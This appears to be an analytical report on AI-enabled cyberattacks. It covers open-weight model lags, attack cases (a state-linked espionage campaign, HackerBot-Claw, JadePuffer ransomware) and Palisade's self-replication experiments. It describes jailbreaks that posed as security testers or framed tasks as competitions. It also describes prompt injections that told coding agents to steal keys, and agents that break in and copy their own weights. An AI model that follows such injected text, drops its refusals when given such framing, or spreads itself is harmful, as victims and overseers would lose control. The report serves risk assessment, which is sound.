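Each of AISI's narrow tasks tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. The easiest are suited to someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest to a specialist with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt. AISI then found closed models with a similar success rate and counted the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex,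 released in February.

The simulated networks test whether a model can keep an attack going. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers and requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than results from the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because a step is too difficult or because the model loses track of a long plan.

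Epoch AI's general figure comes from an index that combines many published tests. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available, found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better, and averaged the gaps. The test for "significantly better" is generous to open-weight models, because it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

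So much of the disagreement comes from the choice of ability and the rule for calling two models equal. CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4-Pro and AISI's five describe the same model, but CAISI measured its overall ability and AISI only its cyber skills. The estimates also differ in when they measure the lag. AISI counted from one release to another, which gives the lag on the day an open-weight model comes out. The lag then grows until a better open-weight model appears, because closed models keep improving. Epoch AI's daily average includes those waiting periods.

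Epoch AI thinks its general estimate may be too short, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead than the public one.

It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Epoch AI's general figure rose from about 3 months to 4, and its October figure for cyber is at the upper end of AISI's range. These numbers are consistent with a lag that has stayed at roughly half a year and varied with each release.

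A model that lags by only a few months can still be much less capable. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, even though its cyber skills matched those of a model only four months older. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate how soon open-weight models would make similar jumps.

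The lag also doesn't measure how long a particular attacker must wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic study of decisions to release weights, distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time an attacker needs to find an adequate substitute by any means. An attacker with a stolen account may not have to wait at all, while one without suitable hardware may have to wait much longer than the lag.

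### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were due to be published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards working exploits for 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. The assessment does not convert the scores into a lag in months.

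The difference was greatest at the last stage, where an exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target. The strongest American models, with their safeguards off, reached this stage on about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path to the end, so a real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack. But a model that succeeds in only one attempt in ten could still be useful to an attacker with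 many possible victims.

GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 within weeks. Z.ai published its weights on 25 August, and Anthropic ran it on the same 41 flaws, ten times each. Kumari reports that it produced complete exploits in 50 of the 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On that measure, an open-weight model had nearly matched a landmark closed model in less than five months. GLM-5.3 also worked with human researchers in another session, where it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them so that a malicious web page could read files on a visitor's computer.

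Other results for GLM-5.3 point to both shorter and longer lags. In Z.ai's own comparison, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure alone, there would be no lag. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen attack scenarios that require a series of dependent steps, and it completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but Irregular had first seen the same progression in closed models with GPT-5.2, released eight months earlier.

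Memorisation may explain some of the high scores. When Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model drew on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. Comparing altered code with a memorised original is much easier than finding an unfamiliar flaw. Help Net Security notes that Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so such tests are less reliable for every model. The attack scenarios are probably a better guide to what GLM-5.3 can do for an attacker, though they too used simulated networks.

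### What a six-month lag means

One way to turn a lag into a difference in ability is to use task length. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If open-weight models follow the same curve L months later, and the horizon doubles every D months, the closed model's horizon is longer by a factor of

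2^(L/D)

If the length of task that AI models can complete half the time doubles every 3.6 months, a six-month lag puts the best closed model ahead of the best open-weight model by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. If the closed model could complete a 20-hour task half the time, the open-weight model could complete one of about six hours. The factor is 2.2 for a four-month lag and 3.8 for a seven-month lag.

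The biggest assumption is that the trend applies to open-weight models and to attacks. METR tested leading models, largely on ordinary software work. The study of attack tasks found a longer doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024, which reduces the factor for a six-month lag to about 2.1. The newest models in that study were from early 2026, so it would have missed any later acceleration. A factor between two and four seems reasonable, but a more precise estimate would be misleading.

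Task length is an uncertain measure. METR (2026) noted in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark trend with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. In those records, the tasks that AI completed 80% of the time would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, less than a thirtieth of the length the trend implied.

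Messy conditions affect the length of the models' time horizons more than the ratio between them. If they shorten every horizon by the same proportion, the closed model still leads by the same factor. But if open-weight models do worse on unfamiliar work, as their results on private tests suggest, the factor is larger in practice.

Measuring capability at a 50% success rate can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, considers the full curve of success against task length a more complete summary than the single 50% figure. An attacker who sends an agent after a thousand companies can profit from a task it completes 2% of the time. An attacker trying to break into one particular ministry needs a much higher success rate, so a six-month lag may determine whether the agent is useful to them.

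Attackers can also make up some of the lag with money. In the study of attack tasks, researchers reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed and allowed it 10 million tokens for each. Its time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a factor of 3.4, which is slightly more than the calculated effect of a six-month lag. Open-weight models might not gain as much from extra tokens, but the result means an attacker's budget can matter as much as the model's age.

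### The cost of running a model

Attackers who have a model's weights still need hardware to run it. The table gives the minimum number of 80-gigabyte processors needed to load each model and what they would cost at Zhang's price of $40,000 each. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the size of GLM-5.3-Flash, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives the size of Kimi K3.

| Model | Number of weights | Memory for the weights | Processors | Purchase price |
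|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's larger downloadable model | 117 billion | 61 gigabytes, already compressed | 1 | $40,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 640 gigabytes | 8 | $320,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1.5 terabytes | 19 | $760,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 terabytes | 70 | $2.8 million |

The last three rows assume two bytes per weight. Compressing the weights to half a byte would cut the memory needed to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality, and Kimi K3 would then need 18 processors. But the table leaves out the working memory needed for long tasks, the machines that hold the processors, and electricity. Few attackers would buy all this. They could instead rent the processors, which costs far less at the start but leaves traces with the hosting company.

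An attacker who doesn't need complete privacy can pay a hosting company by the token to run an open-weight model. This is cheap because many customers share the same machines. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand attempts would cost about $46,000 with GLM-5.2 or $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85,000 with Opus. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far into the network, so the cheapest model is not necessarily the best value. AISI ran the models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

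Skilled attackers can keep costs low by choosing their targets carefully. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws in Chrome, and it combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. In Epoch AI's tests with the full model on Firefox, working exploits cost roughly $1,000 each. Both sums are small for a criminal group, though the researchers knew which flaws to start from and how to judge the result.

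An attacker who wants complete privacy on a small budget has to accept a weaker model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. If the lag is a full year and METR's doubling time holds, a closed model's time horizon would be about ten times that of a model on a home gaming computer.

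## What have attackers' AI agents done so far?

AI agents have broken into real organisations, stolen passwords and destroyed data for attackers. In the best-documented cases, people prepared the attack and an agent carried out most of the steps. It is harder to say how many of these agents were beyond their developers' control, because some attackers used hosted models and others left no proof of which model they used.

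### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case involved a hosted model, so the developer could detect the attack and cut it off. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

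The group had built a harness that divided each attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. The copies mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of this work without human help, sometimes making several requests a second. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, which slowed the group down because the operators had to check its results.

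People chose the targets and approved the main steps: the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that people also had to build the framework around Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation.

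The operators got past Claude's safety training by pretending to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Each small task also looked legitimate when Claude saw it without the rest of the attack. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found other attackers succeeding with equally simple tricks, such as claiming to own the equipment they wanted to attack.

Anthropic knew which model the group used because the requests passed through its servers. It spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations. But some intrusions had succeeded before the bans. There was also evidence that the group had already handed its access to victims' networks to other teams, and closing a Claude account would not have removed those teams.

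Anthropic did not name the victims, and only Anthropic has the full records of what Claude did. Live Science reports that experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation was. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise Claude's abilities, and it recommends AI for defence in its account of the campaign. But it also admitted that its safeguards had failed for a time, which it had little reason to invent.

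### HackerBot-Claw

Many software projects on GitHub run automatic checks whenever someone proposes a change to their code. If a project sets up these checks badly, a stranger can propose a change containing hostile code, and the project's systems will run it with access to the project's passwords. In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began searching for projects with this weakness. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, counted at least seven targets over ten days, including Microsoft and Datadog projects.

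The account used a different technique against each target and revised its attempts when they failed. It attacked awesome-go, a popular directory of software, six times in 18 hours. On the final attempt, it stole a token, a temporary digital key that allowed its holder to change the project's contents.

The attack on Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for vulnerabilities, did the most damage. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the attacker stole a more powerful token that worked across the organisation behind Trivy. In under 45 minutes, the attacker made the project private, deleted 97 published versions and released a malicious code editor add-on under the organisation's name. The add-on started any AI coding tools it found on a developer's computer and gave them instructions to collect passwords and keys, which described the theft as a legally required compliance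 investigation.

Cohen looked for the public GitHub pages that one version of the add-on would have created from victims' accounts, and found none. Either nobody installed that version, or the stolen data left by another route.

The attacker also tried to hijack an honest operator's agent. One targeted project used Claude to review proposed changes, so the attacker replaced Claude's instruction file with instructions to alter the project and post a false approval. Claude identified the trick and refused, then refused a subtler version 12 minutes later. The project had also limited Claude's tools, so Claude couldn't have altered the project even if it had followed the instructions.

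Cohen found signs of both automation and human control. The account uploaded its first change to one project 11 seconds after copying it, which suggests the change was ready in advance. But someone had manually started 10 of the 69 runs of the system that updated the account's public profile. About half an hour after the Trivy theft, someone also made those updates less frequent, perhaps to attract less attention. Cohen concluded that a person chose the targets and the general methods, and used a language model to carry out the attacks. The longer version of Cohen's report is less definite and calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous".

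According to its profile, the account ran on Claude Opus 4.5. An operator can write anything in a profile, and Cohen lists the model only as a claim. If the claim is true, this was another misuse of a hosted model, and Anthropic could have cut off access.

The attack on Trivy disrupted downloads for its users and erased years of releases. The evidence for the campaign is unusually good because many of the proposed changes and records of the automatic checks were public. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, published its own description of the damage. The Open Source Security Foundation, a non-profit, also confirmed the campaign in a warning titled *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026).

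The researchers disagree about how many attacks succeeded, partly because they read the records differently. Sharma gives figures of four, five and six in different parts of the same report, InfoQ (2026) gives five of seven, and Cohen confirmed that hostile code ran in three of six projects. In Microsoft's project, for example, a step that should have taken milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes. Sharma thinks the attacker's code probably ran during that time, but Cohen treats this as unconfirmed.

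The operator's motive is also unclear. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* suggests that the account probably belonged to someone testing the security of open-source projects. A message left in Trivy fits that theory. It said the powerful token was no longer valid and told the owner, "You're safe now". But a well-meaning tester would have had no reason to delete 97 releases or publish an add-on that steals passwords. The account asked for cryptocurrency donations, but Cohen found that nobody had sent any.

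### JadePuffer

Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's data and demand payment for the key. On 1 July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig described what it considered the first documented ransomware operation run from start to finish by a language model. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, explains that the agent got in through an exposed server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. The flaw it exploited was well known, and The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* notes that a fix had been available for more than a year.

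The agent searched the first server for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to commercial AI models. It then attacked a second server, which held a company's working database. It created an administrator account there but failed to log in. 31 seconds later, it sent new commands that checked a likely cause, deleted the faulty account and created one that worked.

The agent then encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It had displayed the encryption key only once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. After leaving the note, the agent went on to delete whole databases.

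The ransom note listed a Bitcoin payment address that appears as an example in technical documentation. The address also belongs to an active wallet, and Clark couldn't tell whether the model had copied it from its training data or the operator had supplied it. According to a comment in the agent's code, the deleted data had been backed up to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

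According to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, Clark explained in an interview that a person had set up the attack, directed it and provided its servers. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* adds that the person chose the victim and found the first credentials. Clark was correcting the impression from early news coverage that nobody had directed the attack. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, had described an operation with "no human at the keyboard".

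The agent used those credentials to log in to the database server as its most powerful user. Sysdig's original report described the password's origin as unknown. Clark later said, according to Financial Express, that it came from an earlier, unrelated break-in by a person. The agent did a great deal once inside the database, but a human had already done one of the hardest parts of the attack by obtaining the password.

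Nobody has publicly identified the model behind JadePuffer. Financial Express mentions a theory from Microsoft researchers that the attacker used an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If they are right, JadePuffer was a fully attacker-operated system. But the theory is second-hand, and the attacker could also have used a commercial model through a stolen account.

Sysdig inferred the damage from commands it captured on the Langflow server and did not examine the victim's database. The Langflow server may have been a decoy, since Clark refers to a "jail" that held the agent's files and to text planted for the agent to read. If so, the break-in there harmed nobody, but the captured commands still suggest that the database, which was on a second server, belonged to a real company.

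The evidence that a model produced the commands is fairly strong. The code contained detailed comments that people rarely write in disposable commands, the agent made specific repairs quickly, and it responded to the meaning of the planted text. None of this rules out a person watching and occasionally stepping in.

The Decoder pointed out in July that neither the victim nor the police had confirmed the attack, and that Sysdig sells products to detect such attacks. Brandefense (2026) wrote in October that it still knew of no official confirmation. The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) covered the case in August, but its guests were Sysdig's own researchers.

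The operator returned to the same Langflow server in July, this time with ransomware designed to destroy AI models. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the ransomware targeted about 180 file types, including model weights and training data. When the agent couldn't download the ransomware to the right place, it wrote and revised scripts until it found another route, which took less than six minutes. The new ransomware also kept the encryption key in a form that the operator could unlock, so a victim who paid might recover the data.

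A shared contact address links the two attacks, and Clark found no evidence that data was stolen in either. Sysdig estimates that replacing a custom model could cost a typical business $75,000 to $500,000, but it did not identify a victim who had lost that much.

### Agents running on hijacked models

The agent that Symantec captured ran on other people's models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Symantec's researchers set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and recorded the agent's full instructions in the summer of 2026. They published their findings on 21 October.

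The instructions gave the agent about 74 tools and allowed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It could search the internet for targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers. It could also reinfect computers it had already broken into. People had supplied the tools and instructions. The agent could use either an exposed private model or a commercial one accessed with a stolen key.

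The decoy never ran the agent's tools, so Symantec learned what the operators wanted the agent to do but not how well it could do it. An agent with permission to take 100,000 actions might get stuck after ten. The capture is good evidence that someone had prepared a broad automated attack, but it doesn't show that the attack harmed anyone.

Other researchers have found attackers trying similar arrangements. In March 2026, Zenity Labs recorded someone connecting HexStrike AI, a collection of 150 attack tools, to an exposed model server. In June, Sysdig described an attack tool, still in development, that sent its requests to a stranger's private model. Such tools may make hundreds of requests in a single attack, and an exposed private model lets the attacker make them for free and without limit.

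Attackers who use a stranger's server this way come closer to running an AI system themselves than the espionage group did, because only the server's owner can shut them out.

### How autonomous were the attacks?

Much of the dispute over these cases comes from calling a whole operation "autonomous." An agent may work alone for hours, but on a target that a person chose and with a password that a person stole. Looking at each part of an operation separately makes it clearer what the agent did and what people did.

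| | Espionage campaign | HackerBot-Claw | JadePuffer | Symantec's captured agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets? | People | Probably a person | A person | The agent's instructions told it to search for them |
| Who prepared the tools and servers? | People | Probably a person | A person | People supplied the tools and planned to use hijacked models |
| Who carried out the steps? | Mostly Claude | Mostly a model, probably | A model | A model, if the plan worked |
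| Did anyone approve important steps? | Yes | A person probably stepped in at times | Unknown | The instructions did not require it |
| Who could cut off the model? | Anthropic | Anthropic, if the profile was accurate | Unknown | The hijacked model's owner or provider |

None of the three attacks that went ahead provides good evidence that a model chose to attack anyone without a person's direction. Symantec's agent nominally had the most freedom, but nobody observed it using that freedom. JadePuffer provides the strongest evidence of an agent completing a long series of destructive steps without needing approval for each one.

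More autonomy would let one operator attack more victims, but an AI agent doesn't need to be fully autonomous to help an attacker. If the operator in the espionage campaign spent ten minutes on a task that took Claude four hours, they could in principle supervise 24 tasks at once. That calculation ignores the time needed to check for false results, which Anthropic's evidence suggests could be considerable.

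Cisco Talos found that what attackers achieved with AI depended largely on what they already knew. But experts can package their knowledge for others to use. Trend Micro described an operator who used AI to manage a botnet, a network of infected computers under one person's control. The instructions for rebuilding its control system fitted in a file of about five kilobytes. If the authorities shut down the server, a less skilled person could give the file to an AI tool and set up a replacement in a few minutes.

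### A new kind of attacker, or faster versions of old attacks?

Clark argues that JadePuffer marks a change in who can carry out ransomware attacks. An operator once had to know how to search a network, steal passwords, move between machines and destroy data, or hire people who did. An agent can now combine these steps, so an operator mainly needs the money to run it or a stolen account.

Other security specialists think this overstates the change. In TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*, Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos argues that AI makes attacks faster and more numerous but doesn't fundamentally change how attackers behave. John Bambenek, a security consultant, points out that JadePuffer used a known flaw that the server's owner could have fixed. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*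 (2026) stresses that a person directed the attack and describes the operator as unskilled.

The evidence supports the sceptics' view that the agents' techniques were mostly familiar. HackerBot-Claw exploited well-known mistakes in automatic checks, and Symantec found nothing new in its captured agent's methods. Clark agrees that JadePuffer's individual techniques were neither new nor sophisticated. The espionage group relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available security tools. An organisation that installed updates, changed default passwords and kept its databases off the public internet would have avoided many of these attacks.

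But greater speed can make a familiar attack harder to stop. Datadog's team responded to HackerBot-Claw quickly for a human team, releasing emergency fixes within nine hours according to Sharma, or about twelve and a half according to Cohen. The attacker needed less than 45 minutes to do the main damage to Trivy. Wisniewski notes that agents' repeated failed attempts give defenders a chance to notice them. That helps only if a person or an automatic system can act before the agent finishes.

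Speed also helps attackers prepare. Sophos (2026) describes a criminal who used AI agents to quickly develop ways around security software, work that would have taken a human developer weeks. Sophos later confirmed that the same criminal had deployed ransomware and stolen data. This use of agents is less dramatic than an attack carried out without a human operator, but it connects AI to ordinary crime more clearly.

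Agents mainly threaten neglected systems, but there are many of these, and some have probably escaped attack because no skilled criminal had time for them. Clark expects agents to make it almost free to try every old flaw against every exposed machine. No published case yet shows this succeeding on a large scale. The espionage group targeted the most organisations, about 30, and broke into only a handful.

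These cases also provide little evidence that agents have made crime more profitable. HackerBot-Claw received no donations, and the first JadePuffer attack destroyed the only thing its victim might have paid for. JadePuffer's operator apparently fixed that mistake within weeks, though an operator who only wanted to cause damage would not have needed to.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products or AI models. They have the best access to attacks, but they also gain customers and attention by announcing the first case of a new threat. Their methods also detect some kinds of attacker more easily than others. A decoy catches agents that search widely for easy targets, and researchers recognise AI-written code most easily when the operator leaves the model's comments in it. A careful operator running a downloaded model could avoid detection by either method, so the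 known cases may not be representative of all attacks.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) provides an early count of AI agents among attackers, from outside the security industry. Reworr and Volkov, of the research organisation Palisade Research, left a decoy server on the internet for about three months and tested visitors for signs that an AI agent was in control. By January 2025, they had recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks and found eight possible agents, about one per million attempts. Models have become much more capable since then, so the share could be far higher today.

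## Could such a system spread and keep running without its operator?

In every attack described so far, the agent depended on servers or accounts that somebody could shut down. An agent that copied itself onto other people's computers would be harder to stop, because defenders would have to find and disable every copy. Software that spreads this way is called a worm. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. Like other conventional worms, it carried a fixed set of attacks, so installing the right updates stopped it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that a worm built around a language model could instead study each machine it reaches and devise an attack for it.

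To spread without help, an AI system has to find a reachable machine with suitable hardware, break into it, copy its own weights there and start the copy. Each copy needs computing power, which it must pay for or steal, and enough copies must survive when defenders clean up infected machines. An agent that is very good at breaking in may still fail to spread because it can't get a large model running on an unfamiliar computer.

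### Early tests

The first tests covered only whether a system could copy itself. Xudong Pan's group at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that systems built on two open-weight models could. A copy counted only if it did everything the original did, ran separately from it and stayed running. Some attempts took more than 30 steps.

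In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) then tested 32 models ten times each, and 11 copied themselves at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. The test had four milestones: getting into the target device, transferring the files, starting the model and starting the agent software around it. But the agent already had access to the target, and both "devices" were virtual machines on one physical server, so the result is weak evidence about whether these systems could have broken into anything.

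OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested their own models on parts of the task and judged the risk minimal. Pan and colleagues objected that neither company had described its harness in enough detail for others to check, and that a model can fail with one harness and succeed with another. Pan's team mostly tested open-weight models because a copied agent that relies on OpenAI's servers stops working when OpenAI cuts it off.

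In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which separately scores an AI system's ability to obtain resources, get weights out of a developer's systems, set up a model on new hardware, and persist there. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks.

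That standard is lenient, because an agent that completes a task on only 7% of single attempts would meet it. A worm has to complete the steps in sequence, and if each of four steps has an 80% chance of success, its chance of finishing is only 41%. RepliBench can show which step is holding a model back, but a high score doesn't mean the model could replicate from start to finish. AISI later reported that scores on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that no model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

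### The Palisade experiment

In May 2026 Palisade Research put an agent on one simulated machine and a web application with one planted weakness on another. A single prompt told the agent to break in, find login details and copy a complete working system, including the model and its harness, to the target. The open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

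The researchers tracked the agent's progress through eight milestones. The first four covered the break-in: finding the web application, obtaining login details, logging in and gaining full control of the machine. The other four were locating the model files, transferring the weights, starting the model and receiving an answer from the copy. A run succeeded only if it reached the last milestone.

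| Model | Total runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
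| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |

Excluding refusals greatly raises the success rate of some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all its runs. The rate that excludes refusals is still the better guide to what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker can train refusals away, and Palisade found that describing the task as a competition or a safety test often prevented them.

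The samples are small, so Qwen3.6-27B's lead over the larger Qwen3.5-122B could be partly luck. The 95% confidence intervals are about 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B and 10% to 33% for Qwen3.5-122B. The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, released nine months apart, is far too big for luck to explain.

Copying held the models back more than hacking did. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 30 of its 47 runs, but located the model files in only 12. Most of that drop occurred when the first agent handed over to a helper agent meant to do the copying. Qwen3.6-27B handled this step well and transferred its weights in 27 of the 28 runs in which it had full control, but failed to get the copy running in 11 of those runs. Palisade attributes most failures after the handover to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of space in their context windows. A better harness could probably fix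 many of these failures even with the same model.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.5-122B from a machine that an earlier agent had set up and gave it a new target with a different weakness. It succeeded in 9% of runs at this second stage and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. The success rate may have declined because the copies were less reliable than the original or because the later targets were harder.

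One test used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and left it alone. It broke into the second machine, installed itself and passed on the original prompt. The copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth, each time through a different kind of weakness. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended it while the last copy could still continue. Because this was a single chain, it shows that such a sequence can happen but not how often it would.

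The test conditions were much easier than those an attacker would face on the internet. The researchers planted a simple flaw in every target, and no target had a web application firewall, intrusion detection or other active defences. The applications also stored login details for the underlying machine, which real ones rarely do. The prompt named the target, and the researchers supplied machines with suitable graphics processors (GPUs) and enough disk space. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered self-replication less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords, but saw it as a warning of where those threats are heading.

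### When would the copies multiply?

A worm spreads only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy. A simple model of this is

R = n × p × (1 − d)

where R is the expected number of new copies per copy, n is the number of machines each copy attacks, p is the chance that an attack produces a working copy, and d is the share of new copies that defenders remove before they can reproduce. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infectious diseases. If R is above 1 the population grows, and if R is below 1 it eventually dies out.

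Suppose each copy attacks ten machines and nobody removes any copies, so n = 10 and d = 0. With Palisade's second-stage success rate of 9%, R is 0.9 and the worm dies out. With the 33% that Qwen3.6-27B achieved, R is 3.3, and the tenth generation alone would contain about 150,000 copies. A fairly modest improvement in the model or its harness can therefore turn a worm that dies out into one that spreads very fast.

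To stop the spread, defenders would have to bring R below 1. At R = 3.3, that means removing about 70% of new copies before they reproduce, which is difficult when Palisade's agents took only 30 to 60 minutes per replication. If each copy could find only three vulnerable machines, R would be 0.99 even without removals.

A worm with R below 1 can still do damage. At R = 0.9, one starting copy leads to an expected total of ten, including itself, so an attacker who launched 100 copies could expect about 1,000 in total before the worm died out. That may be enough to extort money from a few hundred companies.

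The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that n is ten. Palisade gave its agents their targets and didn't test whether they could find any. The supply of reachable GPU servers limits n, which also shrinks as the worm spreads because copies increasingly run into machines that other copies have already taken. p would be lower on the internet than in the laboratory, where every target had a flaw. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* mentions a public simulator from Palisade that shows a worst case, but a simulator can't determine how many servers are vulnerable.

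### The shortage of suitable machines

According to Palisade, the main obstacle to replication outside a laboratory is finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100 processors and about 119 gigabytes of disk space. Qwen3.6-27B needs a single A100, an older data-centre processor, and could fit on a top consumer graphics card. Few servers exposed to the internet have such hardware, but their number is growing and capable models are getting smaller.

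An agent could rent its hardware instead. At Palisade's price of $1 to $2 an hour, one A100 costs $168 to $336 a week. The blogging agent mentioned earlier, which earned about $200 in a week, might just have covered that, with little left over for a second copy. Anthropic's researchers suggest that a worm could sell its model's output through a freelancing service, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. To do this, the worm would need customers, a way to receive payment and a hosting company that didn't check its clients closely. Stealing computing power avoids all three requirements, which is why the supply of vulnerable machines matters so much.

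#### Sharing stolen processors

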